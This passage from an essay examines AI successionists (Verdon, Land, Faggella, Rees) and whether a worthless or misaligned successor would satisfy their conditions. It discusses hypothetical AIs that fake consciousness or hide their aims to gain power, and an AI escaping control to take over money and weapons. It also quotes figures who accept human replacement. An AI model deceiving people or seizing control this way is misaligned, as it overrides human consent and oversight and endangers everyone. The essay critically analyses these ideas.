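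Someone who cared only about cooperation and voluntary change would have to say no. If Sutton said yes, he would be adding a condition that he has so far only hinted at, and the next question would be how he would check that his own agents meet it. Patel could have raised this when Sutton asked him whether there were any universal values, by proposing that it is better for there to be somebody around than nobody.

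## Guillaume Verdon and Nick Land on the paperclip maximizer

Page expected free AIs to turn out well, but nobody recorded a reason. Guillaume Verdon and Nick Land do give reasons, arguing that a worthless successor would lose to a better one or couldn't exist at all. Verdon argues from physics, and Land from his view of what intelligence is.

### The founding text of e/acc

Verdon worked on quantum machine learning at Google before he founded Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI. Under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, he announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in a tweet in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He explained the thinking behind it that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

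Verdon's argument starts with the origin of life. When energy flows through matter, he writes, the matter rearranges itself to capture more of that energy. The universe favours arrangements that take in more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, the disorder left over once the energy is spent). Things that copy themselves do this better, so evolution is a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence helps further by finding patterns that lead to more resources. He describes companies and states as larger organisms that compete in the same way, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the useful ones. He calls this tendency the "will of the universe" and says that e/acc aims to follow it and speed it up.

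Verdon's vision of the future doesn't require humans. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that consciousness and intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. He compares attachment to the human form to the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and adds that we would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared its own offshoots.

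A reader commenting below the text imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. When the podcaster Lex Fridman raised a milder version of this objection, Verdon replied that you have to obey gravity whether or not you believe in it. That's true, but people can still choose to build aeroplanes while obeying gravity.

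### What the physics shows

The physics comes mainly from Jeremy England, who developed it at MIT. He studies driven systems, meaning matter that something keeps pushing energy into, as sunlight does to the surface of the Earth. He builds on a theorem by Gavin Crooks. Imagine a film of some jostling molecules, and then the same film run backwards. The theorem gives the ratio of their probabilities:

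probability forwards ÷ probability backwards = e^S

Here S is the entropy the process produces, measured in suitable units, and e is about 2.72. If S is 10, the forward version is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse, so a process that produces a lot of entropy almost never runs in reverse.

But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal, and Verdon needs to compare two different futures. He told Fridman that a future that burns more energy is "exponentially more likely" than one that burns less. England's *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly* (2015) does compare different outcomes, but the energy that a system absorbs and gives off along the way is only one factor. The likelihood of each outcome also depends on how much energy the arrangement stores and how easily the matter can get into it. For example, a forest fire would release an enormous amount of energy,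 but the trees may stand for centuries if nothing sets them alight.

Physicists disagree about how far England's idea extends. Marco Baiesi and Christian Maes argued in 2018 that living things don't always become more efficient by giving off more energy. In 2021, England himself, with Pavel Chvykov and others, found that groups of simple robots tended to settle into the arrangement that the driving force jostled least, which is not necessarily the one that uses the most energy. These results are about small systems and fall far short of establishing a law about civilisations.

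Even if there were such a law, it would be a strange guide to what is worth having. The fact that a person gives off several thousand times as much heat per kilogram as the Sun seems to support Verdon, but a bonfire gives off more per kilogram than either.

### Applying the criterion to paperclips

E/acc measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses as much energy as its planet receives from its star, Type II uses the star's whole output, and Type III uses the output of a galaxy. A paperclip maximizer that turned the galaxy into factories would be Type III, so by this measure it would have made far more progress than we have.

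Verdon's wording does leave him room to reject the paperclip maximizer. He writes in one place that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, and in another that e/acc wants civilisations that turn free energy into "utility". In most of the text, utility seems to mean whatever helps a system to keep going and grow, and the paperclip factories would have plenty of that. A paperclip universe may have no utility if the word means being good for somebody, but then energy use was not his real criterion.

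He could also reply that paperclips waste metal. A finished paperclip captures no energy, so a rival that put all its metal into solar collectors and copies of itself should grow faster and crowd out the paperclip maximizer.

This reply is clever, but it fails for two reasons. First, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would see the problem and put off making paperclips until it had no rivals left, and until then it could grow about as fast as anything else. Second, the rival is no better, because a galaxy of machines that collect energy to build more collectors is as pointless as a galaxy of paperclips, yet Verdon's criterion ranks it higher. A critic who wants to test him should probably ask about the collectors instead of the paperclips.

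### Why he thought "zombies" would lose

In 2022, Verdon considered a successor without consciousness, though not one that made paperclips. He wrote to people alarmed by AI that they need not worry about creating "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious ones.

Verdon's reply seems to imply that he approves of AI successors only if they are conscious, and this matters more than the physics in it. He reassured his readers that zombies would lose, which would be odd unless a future of zombies were something to regret. An unconditional successionist would have said that if zombies win, the universe must prefer them.

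Verdon's reason for expecting zombies to lose is weak. He suggests that intelligence becomes conscious past a certain scale, much as water freezes below a certain temperature, but gives no evidence. In Bostrom's uninhabited society, the zombies won. If having experiences uses energy and does nothing useful, competition for energy should tend to eliminate experience. Verdon's argument therefore requires experience either to be useful or to come automatically with high intelligence, and both are open questions.

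Also, if the first superintelligence felt nothing and took over everything within reach, a conscious rival that could beat it might never arise. And even if he is right that high intelligence always brings consciousness, the winner could still be a paperclip maximizer.

### What he told Lex Fridman

Fridman interviewed Verdon for nearly three hours in December 2023, shortly after Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos. Nobody mentions paperclips in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, but several of Verdon's answers are relevant to the paperclip maximizer.

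Verdon said that e/acc was partly about appreciating "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe", and that we had a responsibility to spread it because the alternative to growth was death. Fridman then asked whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans, but first supposed that AI could carry the same flame of consciousness forward. He therefore skipped the most important question, which was whether the successor would be conscious.

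Verdon answered that humans would most likely augment themselves with AI and live alongside other AIs with no tie to biology. He said we "may dilute ourselves", and later added that we will converge on whatever configuration of matter leads to maximal growth. He seems to have assumed that consciousness and maximal growth go together. If they don't, he has said that consciousness is precious and that something else will win, without saying which he would support.

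Fridman came closer to the objection when he raised Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon replied that the market was already a kind of natural selection among AIs and kept the ones useful to people. He compared this to humans turning wolves into dogs, and said it wasn't clear to him that AI alone would beat humans and AI together.

The comparison explains quite well why a company would stop paying for an AI that ignored its orders and made paperclips, but not what would happen once AIs controlled much of the money. Dogs became friendly because people decided which ones got fed and bred, and AIs that didn't depend on people in this way would be under much less pressure to behave. Verdon also relies here on a different selection process from the one in his founding text. There the universe selects for growth, whereas here customers select for usefulness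 to humans, and a worthless successor could succeed at growth without being useful to humans.

He also said that a single intelligence that tries to perceive, predict and control the whole world has "never been the optimum". Even an AI, he argued, would struggle to run a company where all 10,000 employees reported directly to it. Hierarchies have emerged in both nature and business instead, with each level handling its own part of the problem.

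Perhaps so, but a hierarchy can serve a single goal, as a company's does when it exists to make money. A paperclip maximizer could also be organized as a hierarchy, with a subordinate system in every solar system working to make paperclips.

In the founding text, Verdon also argues that variety keeps a system adaptable, so a uniform one will eventually fall behind. He cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster the more fitness varies in a population. The theorem doesn't show that the fittest thing is worth having. Falling behind is also only a problem for a machine that still has competitors.

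Verdon objected to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, because they measure progress by how people feel. He said this measure is easy to game, since people could scroll TikTok for ever or have devices in their brains keep them happy, whereas energy "cannot be gamed". But energy use can be gamed too, even though nobody can fake a joule. Gaming a measure means raising the number without getting what it was supposed to stand for, and a paperclip maximizer does that, as does a data centre that runs all night computing nothing.

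Verdon thought that any alien life we saw would most likely be a swarm of self-replicating probes, which is roughly what his physics would lead one to expect. Yet he didn't suggest that we should step aside for it. He wanted humans to become "formidable" quickly, so that neither aliens nor "a form of AI that disrupts us" could catch us unprepared. If he wanted whatever captures the most energy to prevail, he would have no reason to prepare a defence.

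### The debate with Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy runs the AI safety company Conjecture and thinks that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone unless governments restrain it. He debated Verdon for almost three hours in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, which MLStreetTalk released on 3 February 2024. Two entries in its chapter list, "False vacuum collapse method?" and "Optimizing for growth vs value", pose much the same challenge as the paperclip maximizer, though no entry mentions paperclips.

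Physicists speculate that empty space might be a false vacuum, meaning that it is not in its lowest possible energy state. If some region dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, by a viewer who mostly sided with Verdon, paraphrases an exchange about an hour and a half into the debate. Leahy remarked that e/acc was evidently not about maximizing entropy. Verdon agreed and said it was about maximizing free energy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

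The viewer thought this was bad faith, because anyone's values look monstrous if you push them far enough. For example, someone who wants to stop AI could do so by wiping out humanity. A commenter defended Leahy, saying that a superintelligence would push a goal to its limit in just this way. I think the commenter is partly right, because Verdon offers energy as a replacement for other measures of progress, and a replacement has to work in extreme cases too. The viewer's objection would be good if Verdon had offered energy as one value among several.

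Verdon's distinction between entropy and free energy gives a movement that wants energy captured a reason to oppose false vacuum collapse, which would destroy everything and leave nothing to capture energy. The distinction doesn't provide the same reason to oppose a paperclip maximizer, which would continue to capture energy.

Verdon seems to have described energy as one value among several at least once. Zvi Mowshowitz, who took timestamped notes on the debate, reports in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly but clearly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only final values. Mowshowitz is a critic, but his report is better evidence than an opponent's memory of a party, because he wrote from a recording that anyone can check and the admission makes Verdon look more reasonable than Mowshowitz usually thinks he is.

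If Verdon values other things besides growth for their own sake, a paperclip universe can maximize growth and still be bad by his standards. His other values aren't listed in the note. A commenter on Mowshowitz's earlier post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says Verdon has said that a world with less consciousness would have less value. The comment is second-hand and doesn't quote Verdon, but it fits what he wrote in 2022 and told Fridman in 2023.

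Mowshowitz also complains that Verdon kept switching between a modest claim and a much stronger one, and describes him as thoughtful in the debate but belligerent on Twitter. Any single statement is therefore an unreliable guide to Verdon's view. The admission may have been his considered position, or one he held only briefly under pressure.

### "At peace with all these paths"

By 2026 Verdon sounded less attached to any condition. That year the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him at a conference in Berkeley for Hsu's podcast, Manifold. Hsu asked what Verdon would say to people who accept that something much better than humans may come along but feel that nothing could make up for the loss of humans.

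Verdon answered that evolution gave us a wish to see our own genes and ideas continue. He said he understood that wish, but that we should try to look at the whole thing from the outside. He wanted a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. He suggested judging how sophisticated a form of life is by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. He expected to see unmodified humans, enhanced humans, people merged with machines, and machines with no link to us. "Anything that can happen will happen," he said, "so I'm just at peace with all these paths happening".

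Hsu had asked Verdon about a successor "much, much better than humans", not a worthless one. But a worthless successor could also meet the standard Verdon gave. A paperclip maximizer uses a great deal of energy, and it might last for billions of years because it guards itself and its goal.

He also made it harder to keep consciousness as a condition. He said that when people ask why he is trying to maximize suffering, he asks them what suffering is, because from a physics standpoint it isn't even an objective thing. If that justifies leaving suffering out of the measure, it equally justifies leaving out joy, curiosity and the preciousness of consciousness, which are no more objective in physics. But he evidently does care about suffering, because a few minutes later he said that, since we can't stop progress, we can at least decide not to cause "unnecessary suffering on the way there".

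He still opposed a single AI that dominates everything, which he called nefarious. He said the greatest danger was a huge gap in AI power, and that the way to avoid it was to spread AI widely. This objection would apply to a lone paperclip maximizer, as would Sutton's dislike of central control, but not to a crowd of competing machines that felt nothing.

Verdon's main answer is that a worthless successor would not win. I think he is probably a conditional successionist who trusts competition to meet his conditions, since he keeps saying it will produce things most people would welcome, such as minds that are conscious, varied and useful to humans. The 2026 interview is some evidence against this, because someone at peace with every outcome has no conditions. To find out, somebody would have to ask him about a galaxy of unconscious energy collectors that had already beaten everything else.

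### Land's case against orthogonality

In a footnote to his founding text, Verdon credits Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later attacked the orthogonality thesis in essays on his blog, explicitly in response to people who worried about paperclip maximizers.

The main argument is in *Against Orthogonality* (2013). It begins from something his opponents accept. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had pointed out that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself, gather resources and become more capable. Land builds on this roughly as follows:

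1. Any advanced AI will have these drives, whatever else it wants.
2. Real purposes have no other source. Nature has never produced a final goal except by letting a useful one grow until creatures pursued it for its own sake.
3. The drive to become more intelligent takes in all the others.
4. An intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that directs itself towards anything else.

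Land concludes that "what intelligence wants, in the end, is itself". He thinks it makes no sense that a machine able to redesign its own mind would still care only about paperclips, and he calls such machines "obvious idiots".

*Stupid Monsters* (2014) adds an argument about the nature of thinking. Land argues that because thinking is an activity, a mind must be driven to do it, and he calls this drive the will-to-think. He doesn't believe anyone could build a powerful version of it and keep it serving an unrelated goal. He cites humans as evidence, since billions of years of selection solely for leaving descendants failed to produce people who devote their whole intelligence to having as many children as possible. He argues that if evolution couldn't produce a paperclip maximizer, a laboratory won't either.

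### Getting cleverer for the sake of paperclips

The usual reply is that becoming more intelligent helps achieve almost any goal without replacing it. A paperclip maximizer would spend a thousand years on mathematics if that eventually led to more paperclips. It might look exactly like a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake. Similarly, a student who learns Latin only to become a priest may learn it as well as one who loves it, and we can't tell them apart until after the exam.

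This answers most of the fourth premise, because the two machines would behave alike for as long as they had to compete. But Land still has a good reply. Each time the paperclip maximizer redesigns itself, it must check that the new version will still aim to make paperclips. A machine that doesn't care what it turns into can skip that check and make changes that the maximizer would have to reject. Over many rounds of improvement, this could be a real advantage.

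The size of this advantage depends on how hard it is to preserve goals, which nobody knows. The advantage also matters only in a close race, because a paperclip maximizer with a long lead or no competitors could check its work as carefully as it needed to. So the argument supports a claim about which machines would tend to win under pressure, which is much weaker than the claim that a paperclip maximizer is incoherent.

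The second premise is the most interesting of the four, and it may hurt Land's case. People eat sugar for pleasure, although the taste for it evolved because sugar kept their ancestors alive, and much of what we want seems to have started this way. But any useful aim can become an end in itself, not only the aim of becoming more intelligent. A factory owner wants paperclips because she can sell them. If her machine came to pursue paperclips for their own sake, it would be a clear example of what Land describes.

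His evidence from human evolution has the same problem. He is right that we don't serve the end that evolution selected us for, but we didn't come to want intelligence instead. We want things like food, sex, status and friends, and few people would give up all of those to be a little cleverer. The human case suggests, as people who fear misaligned AI argue, that a process can shape a mind for one goal and produce a mind with quite different goals that nobody chose.

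In *Will-to-Think* (2014), Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might also change his values, in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that refusing is self-defeating, because Gandhi could only reach a reasoned refusal by relying on thought, which is what he would be declining to trust.

This seems wrong to me. A judge can reason carefully that she shouldn't hear her brother's case because her reasoning about him would be unreliable, and she doesn't contradict herself by doing so. Likewise, Gandhi can trust his current thinking and doubt that the man he becomes after taking the pill will use a better mind for good ends. To be sure that he should take it, he would already have to believe that greater intelligence is worth having whatever it does.

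Land does appear to believe that, and his answer relies on this value. When opponents object that an AI with only these drives would be the end of us, he replies that "sadness isn't an argument", any more than it is an argument against the Sun one day swallowing the Earth. This is fair as a point about forecasting, but Land is also asking people to favour the outcome, which nobody asks of them in the Sun's case. The successor he has in mind doesn't need to be conscious, kind or interested in anything we would recognise, as long as it keeps becoming more intelligent. Most people would want to know whether such a mind had any experiences before agreeing that it was better than nothing.

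Even if Land had proved that paperclip maximizers are impossible, we still wouldn't know what he would say about one. Suppose a machine appeared that could redesign itself and outthink every human and every rival, but whose only goal was to make paperclips. Land could admit that he had been wrong about orthogonality and call the result a disaster, but he would then be requiring a successor to have the right goal, namely intelligence. If he instead stood by whatever wins the contest, he would have to side with something he has called an idiot.

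## Daniel Faggella and the conditions stated openly

Daniel Faggella explicitly includes a condition in his definition of the AI he wants. He founded Emerj, an AI market research company, and hosts The Trajectory, the podcast on which he interviewed Sutton. He thinks we might build a worthless successor and should take care not to, whereas Verdon and Land rely on such successors losing or being impossible.

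### What makes a successor worthy

Faggella believes the moral aim of building advanced AI should be to create a mind so able and wise that you would "gladly prefer" to let it decide where life goes next instead of humanity. The phrase comes from WIRED's June 2025 report on his San Francisco symposium. The Center for Genetics and Society reprinted part of that report.

On its own, the definition depends on who "you" are. Someone who loved paperclips above all would gladly choose a paperclip maximizer. Nina Panickssery, who prefers her own kind, would say nothing could qualify. People can also be glad for bad reasons, and a clever AI might win them over by lying about its plans. So Faggella needs to say what a well-informed person ought to look for.

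TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes a written version of Faggella's definition, which mentions capability, intelligence, survival and moral value. A paperclip maximizer could be more capable and intelligent than all of humanity, and much harder to kill. Only the mention of moral value rules it out, and moral value also needs to be explained.

According to WIRED, Faggella told his San Francisco audience that a worthy successor would have two traits, consciousness and autopoiesis. In a conversation recorded on 7 January, Wright and Faggella spent nearly seven minutes on them and slightly longer on whether it matters if an AI is sentient (Wright, 2026, *AI After Us*).

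Requiring consciousness rules out the emptiest futures, including Bostrom's uninhabited society, however rich and peaceful, and a galaxy of unconscious machines that collect energy to build more collectors.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term "autopoiesis" in the 1970s to describe a system that continually produces and maintains itself, as a living cell does. Faggella uses it more broadly, for the ability to evolve and generate new experiences. He thinks most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, so a successor should be able to find it. A machine that gave itself the same pleasant sensation forever would be conscious, but he presumably wouldn't consider it a worthy successor.

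The hard case for Faggella is a paperclip maximizer that has experiences. It would redesign itself, learn new science and spread to other stars, so it has both consciousness and autopoiesis if autopoiesis means growing more powerful. Faggella clearly needs autopoiesis to mean finding new things worth caring about. The machine fails that test because it would treat every discovery as a way to make more paperclips and would guard against ever wanting anything else.

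That meaning creates a problem, because a mind free to find new values might find some that we would hate. Suppose it came to regard pain as the most interesting experience, and filled the galaxy with minds that suffered in ever more inventive ways. Those minds would be conscious and their experiences would be new, but Faggella would surely not call this worthy. In a talk in New York a few months later, he said he hoped AIs would experience bliss, so he seems to be relying on another condition, that the experiences be good, which he could easily add to his list.

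### Vacuum cleaners, and the case for waiting

Faggella told the Wall Street Journal, for David Price's essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", that he didn't want something as mindless as a vacuum cleaner to succeed humans. None of the other four has answered the question about a worthless successor as directly.

The vacuum cleaner is a little too easy an example, because it is stupid as well as unfeeling, and nobody worries that a stupid machine will take over the universe. A critic would ask about a brilliant machine that feels nothing. Faggella would presumably reject that machine too, since he lists consciousness as a separate trait.

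He also supports delaying AI until it is worthy. He told WIRED that the people at his symposium were, if anything, in favour of slowing down. This sets him apart from Verdon, who wants to speed progress up, and from Sutton, who objects to calls for a pause. Press coverage has tended to miss this distinction. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore writes about Price's "cheerful apocalyptics" as a camp, and a picture caption says its members want humanity to create AI life "at all cost". Neither the headline's "secretly" nor the caption's "at all cost" fits Faggella, who states his view openly and would wait for a better AI.

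The case for waiting is strong if you care about the whole future, as Faggella does. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The universe will last so long that even a delay that long would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could contain, while a worthless successor might lose nearly all of it.

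The main argument against waiting is that humans might destroy themselves first and leave nothing behind. So Faggella should, roughly, favour waiting another year whenever it improves the odds of a worthy successor by more than it raises the odds of humans destroying themselves first. Nobody can estimate either change with much confidence, but researchers have only recently begun to study whether AIs could be conscious, so a few more decades of work would probably help a good deal.

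Faggella and Wright also spent about five minutes of their conversation on "succession scenarios to avoid", which suggests that Faggella would not accept just any AI that prevailed.

### San Francisco, and how anyone would know

Faggella held the San Francisco symposium on a Sunday afternoon in a $30 million mansion, with about 100 guests. He told WIRED's reporter in the invitation that the event was about the "posthuman transition" and not about AI "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* reports that he said in a LinkedIn post that the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can).

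Faggella said he organised it because the big AI companies know that AGI will probably end humanity but have no incentive to say so. Whether or not they believe this, he seems to, which makes his view easier to understand. If humanity will probably end anyway, choosing a good successor is like making a will. Even Panickssery accepts that, but she and Faggella disagree about what to do if humanity isn't going to end.

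Two other speakers raised problems for his definition. The writer Ginevra Davis argued that it would be short-sighted to build human preferences into AI permanently, and proposed AIs that look for deeper values we haven't yet discovered. Her proposal fits well with autopoiesis, but it makes a successor's worth hard to judge in advance. If an AI acts on values we haven't discovered, we can't easily tell whether it has found something wonderful or gone wrong.

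The philosopher Michael Edward Johnson said that if value lies in consciousness, building AI without understanding consciousness is a dangerous gamble, because we might enslave an AI that can suffer or trust one that can't suffer.

Faggella thinks it would be bad to treat a conscious AI as a tool, but far worse to hand the future to an AI that feels nothing. People can discover the first mistake and free the AI, but the second may leave nobody to notice it.

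Asking an AI whether it is conscious won't help much, because a system trained on thousands of human descriptions of toothache could write another without ever having had one. Faggella's condition also gives any AI that wants power a reason to fake consciousness, since humans would give up power only to a conscious successor. A paperclip maximizer would have a very strong reason, because it could turn the whole galaxy into paperclips if we believed it, and it would have no scruples about lying.

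Researchers could examine the system's internals instead of relying on what it says, but there is no agreed theory of consciousness, so they wouldn't know what to look for. Autopoiesis might be easier to check. They could watch an AI for several decades to see whether it kept developing new interests, although an AI seeking power could fake those too.

The definition doesn't include a test, so it's unclear what would end the delay that Faggella supports. If nobody ever finds a way to tell whether an AI is worthy, waiting for a worthy one means never handing over, which is also the policy of people who don't want a successor at all.

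### Brad Carson in New York

One of those people, former member of Congress Brad Carson, spoke at the second symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. According to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Carson exclaimed that he wanted AI "to be a tool that allows human flourishing" and insisted that this option was available. Faggella called him brave for coming and told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

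Carson's objection would hold even if Faggella's two traits were the right ones, because Carson doesn't think we need a successor. If AI can remain a tool, a worthy successor has to be better than a human civilisation with extremely good tools. Such a civilisation might cure most diseases and spread to other planets, so it sets a much higher standard than paperclips do.

Faggella could answer that the option won't last because somebody will eventually build an AI that nobody can control. That may be true, but it is a forecast, and it is also a reason to help Carson make the option last longer.

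Keeping a conscious AI as a tool might be slavery, so Carson's plan works best with AIs that feel nothing, but Faggella doesn't want AIs like that to succeed us. They could both support building unconscious AIs only as tools, under firm control, and not building conscious ones until we know what we are doing.

### The flame and the people who carry it

Faggella told the New York audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. He contrasted tying all our moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" with asking what he called the cosmic questions. Sutton similarly told Price that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", according to the extract on Slashdot. Faggella goes further than Sutton by saying what he thinks does matter.

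Faggella compares consciousness, with its capacity for experience and moral value, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that happens to be carrying it. In his view, the flame may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He asks whether we shouldn't let AI carry it, if AI could take it much further than we can and have experiences of bliss that we can't imagine.

The torch is an attractive image, but it doesn't support replacement, because a torch can light another and keep burning. If consciousness is that precious, the obvious goal is more of it, in humans and machines, and the galaxy has plenty of room for both.

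The torch image is also misleading about what happens to people. If every human dies and a conscious AI carries on, no human's experience continues, whereas we can say that the same fire continues when one torch lights another. The AI may have better experiences, but no human will have them.

An AI could have both of Faggella's traits, consciousness and endless inventiveness, and be very happy, yet still kill everyone alive to make space. His conditions protect the amount and variety of value in the universe, but they give existing people no special protection.

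Faggella might say that his definition rules out such an AI because nobody would "gladly prefer" it. That is true for most people, but someone who sees humanity as one torch among many might accept the deaths for the sake of a brighter flame, as people at the symposium apparently would.

Wright's list of topics includes "Dan's cosmic p(doom)". People in AI usually use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI will destroy humanity or permanently take away its control of the future. The cosmic version is presumably the probability that value disappears from the universe. If so, a future in which a worthy AI wiped us out would count as doom in the ordinary sense but not in Faggella's.

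Faggella has discussed gentler possibilities. Koetsier interviewed him after a conference in Panama for *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, and they talked about posthuman bliss in advanced simulations. A successor might offer people a life like that instead of killing them, but kindness to humans isn't one of the two traits. Faggella and Wright also spent a few minutes on whether AI would have any use for us, though an AI that kept us only because we were useful would stop keeping us once we weren't.

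Samuel replies to the successionists that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. This only partly answers Faggella, because a conscious AI would also be someone, and its life could be valuable to it, so her principle gives AIs a claim too. But the principle does explain what is wrong with counting only the total. Replacing eight billion people with eight billion happier AIs would raise the total, but the people would lose everything and none of the gain would go to them.

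Faggella could fix this by adding Scott Alexander's condition that the AIs not replace us by force. He would lose very little, because an AI wise enough to decide the future of life could probably do so without killing anybody.

### A successor trained on human text

After the talks in New York, a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where Samuel heard views much less demanding than Faggella's. A biologist was excited about merging humans with AI. He wanted to let AI work out how to do it and then "take it off the leash", so that it controlled its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of people would make it through.

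A researcher from a major AI company, sitting beside Samuel, said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving. His reason was that companies have trained AIs on human text, so in some sense the human spirit will live on.

His reason implies one condition, that the AI must have learned from what humans wrote. The reason holds just as well if the AI feels nothing, has no curiosity and has killed us all. A paperclip maximizer trained on human text, as today's chatbots are, would fully meet the condition. By this reasoning, someone could feel that the human spirit was in good hands even as that AI destroyed the last library for its metal.

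This standard also rules out AIs that it should accept. An AI could be conscious, kind and delighted by the world but have learned everything from its own experience, somewhat as Sutton hopes his agents will. By this standard, it would have less of the human spirit than a paperclip maximizer trained on the whole internet.

Even the survival of human writing is doubtful. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model to improve its predictions of what comes next, and much of the training text leaves only a faint trace. A machine with a goal of its own would keep what was useful for that goal and could erase the rest. A sealed vault on the Moon would preserve human writing better, and nobody thinks a vault would make human extinction acceptable.

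The researcher was talking over drinks, and Samuel quotes only the end of what he said. He may have had other conditions he didn't mention. "On the cosmic level" might also mean he minded very much on every other level. Still, he offered the training text as a reason to be content with the death of everyone he knew, and it seems a very weak reason.

His remark also shows that people can attend a Worthy Successor symposium without accepting Faggella's standard of worth. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with staff of think tanks that shape American AI policy. The writer Jasmine Sun argues, in an interview that Qureshi summarises, that the personal beliefs of the people who can build the most advanced AIs matter a lot because there are so few of them. If a company's researchers think that training on human text is enough to make an AI worthy, they have no reason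 to wait until an AI is conscious.

### Martin Rees on stepping aside

Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, is probably the most distinguished guest to discuss a similar condition with Faggella. Rees also co-founded a centre at Cambridge that studies threats to human survival, so he evidently takes extinction seriously. Faggella released their interview on 1 August 2025 under the title "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

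The title is Faggella's summary, and Rees may have put the point more cautiously. But the title is close to what Rees had already written. In *On the Future* (2018), he said the future would seem bleak if the machines that come after us were zombies, with no experiences, but asked why we shouldn't welcome their dominance if they were conscious.

One answer is that consciousness alone is a weak reason for humans to step aside. Chickens are conscious, and nobody suggests stepping aside for them. A conscious AI's interests would count, but so would ours, and the same point applies to Page's charge of speciesism.

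Rees seems to want more than consciousness, though. According to the episode notes, The Trajectory's *Martin Rees* (2025), he sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. In this summary, the true tragedy would be to squander the chance of "a vastly more diverse and potent future", rather than to lose our species. Adding diversity is useful because it would exclude a conscious paperclip maximizer that filled the galaxy with copies of itself. It also brings Rees close to Faggella's second trait, perhaps partly because the notes come from Faggella's own podcast.

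A species can end without anybody dying early, if each generation differs slightly from the one before, and Panickssery would accept that kind of ending too. In *On the Future*, Rees points out that the Sun has about six billion years left, and that any creatures who watch it die will be as different from us as we are from bugs. It would be strange to insist that humans stay exactly as they are for that long. But "step aside" sounds like a decision people might face within a few years of building the first conscious AI, when nearly everyone affected would still be alive. Someone can accept that there will be no humans in six billion years and still refuse to make way for a machine soon.

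## Whether an AI that escaped human control would meet the conditions

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Suppose one escaped human control, took over the world's money, machines and weapons, and stayed in charge. Would successionists have got what they wanted?

Four conditions recur in successionists' answers: the successor should be conscious, have worthwhile goals, carry on something of humanity, and take over peacefully or with our agreement. An AI that seizes power fails the last condition because it acts without our agreement. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, so he has grounds to object to this AI even if it is conscious and has worthwhile goals. The AI might gain control through bribery and persuasion instead of violence, and someone who only rules out killing could accept that. But people who hand power to an AI that hid its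 aims have given little meaningful consent.

Robin Hanson worries less about AI than almost anyone else in this debate, but he doesn't expect a friendly handover. In *AI is Acceleration*, he writes that AIs will change their priorities and win conflicts with their human ancestors, much as younger generations have always done with older ones. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he suggests that displaced minds might retire and live off their investments, but warns that this is "far from assured". He thinks a single AI that suddenly improved itself and conquered everything would be less likely to respect their property than a whole world that changed together.

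A future that starts with violence can still be good, though. William of Normandy seized England by force in 1066, and millions of people have lived good lives there since. A successionist who cares mainly about the very long run could deplore the takeover and still think it turned out well, if the AI met the other three conditions.

### Whether it would be conscious

An AI that took over the world would have proved that it was intelligent. VanRullen uses a definition from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who equate intelligence with the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. That definition doesn't mention experience. VanRullen thinks people expect conscious AI soon mainly because they see AI's abilities improving and assume its consciousness is increasing too. Cleverer animals may well have richer inner lives, but animal brains all evolved from similar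 parts, and engineers have produced some of the same abilities in a very different way.

Theories of consciousness differ on whether a computer could be conscious. In global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all the parts that handle perception, memory, action and language, and a computer could presumably do the same. According to integrated information theory, ordinary silicon hardware can't be conscious, whatever program it runs. So two experts could agree about everything the escaped AI did and still disagree about whether it was conscious.

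Researchers already disagree about whether chatbots are conscious. VanRullen reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, thinks they undoubtedly are. VanRullen himself concluded in November 2025 that they probably aren't. He argues that experience requires what he calls grounding, which today's systems don't really have. A person who uses the word "chocolate" has seen, smelled and eaten chocolate as well as read about it, while a language model knows the word mostly through its relations to other words. Even models that handle images are usually built around language, with the other senses added to it, whereas animals had the senses first.

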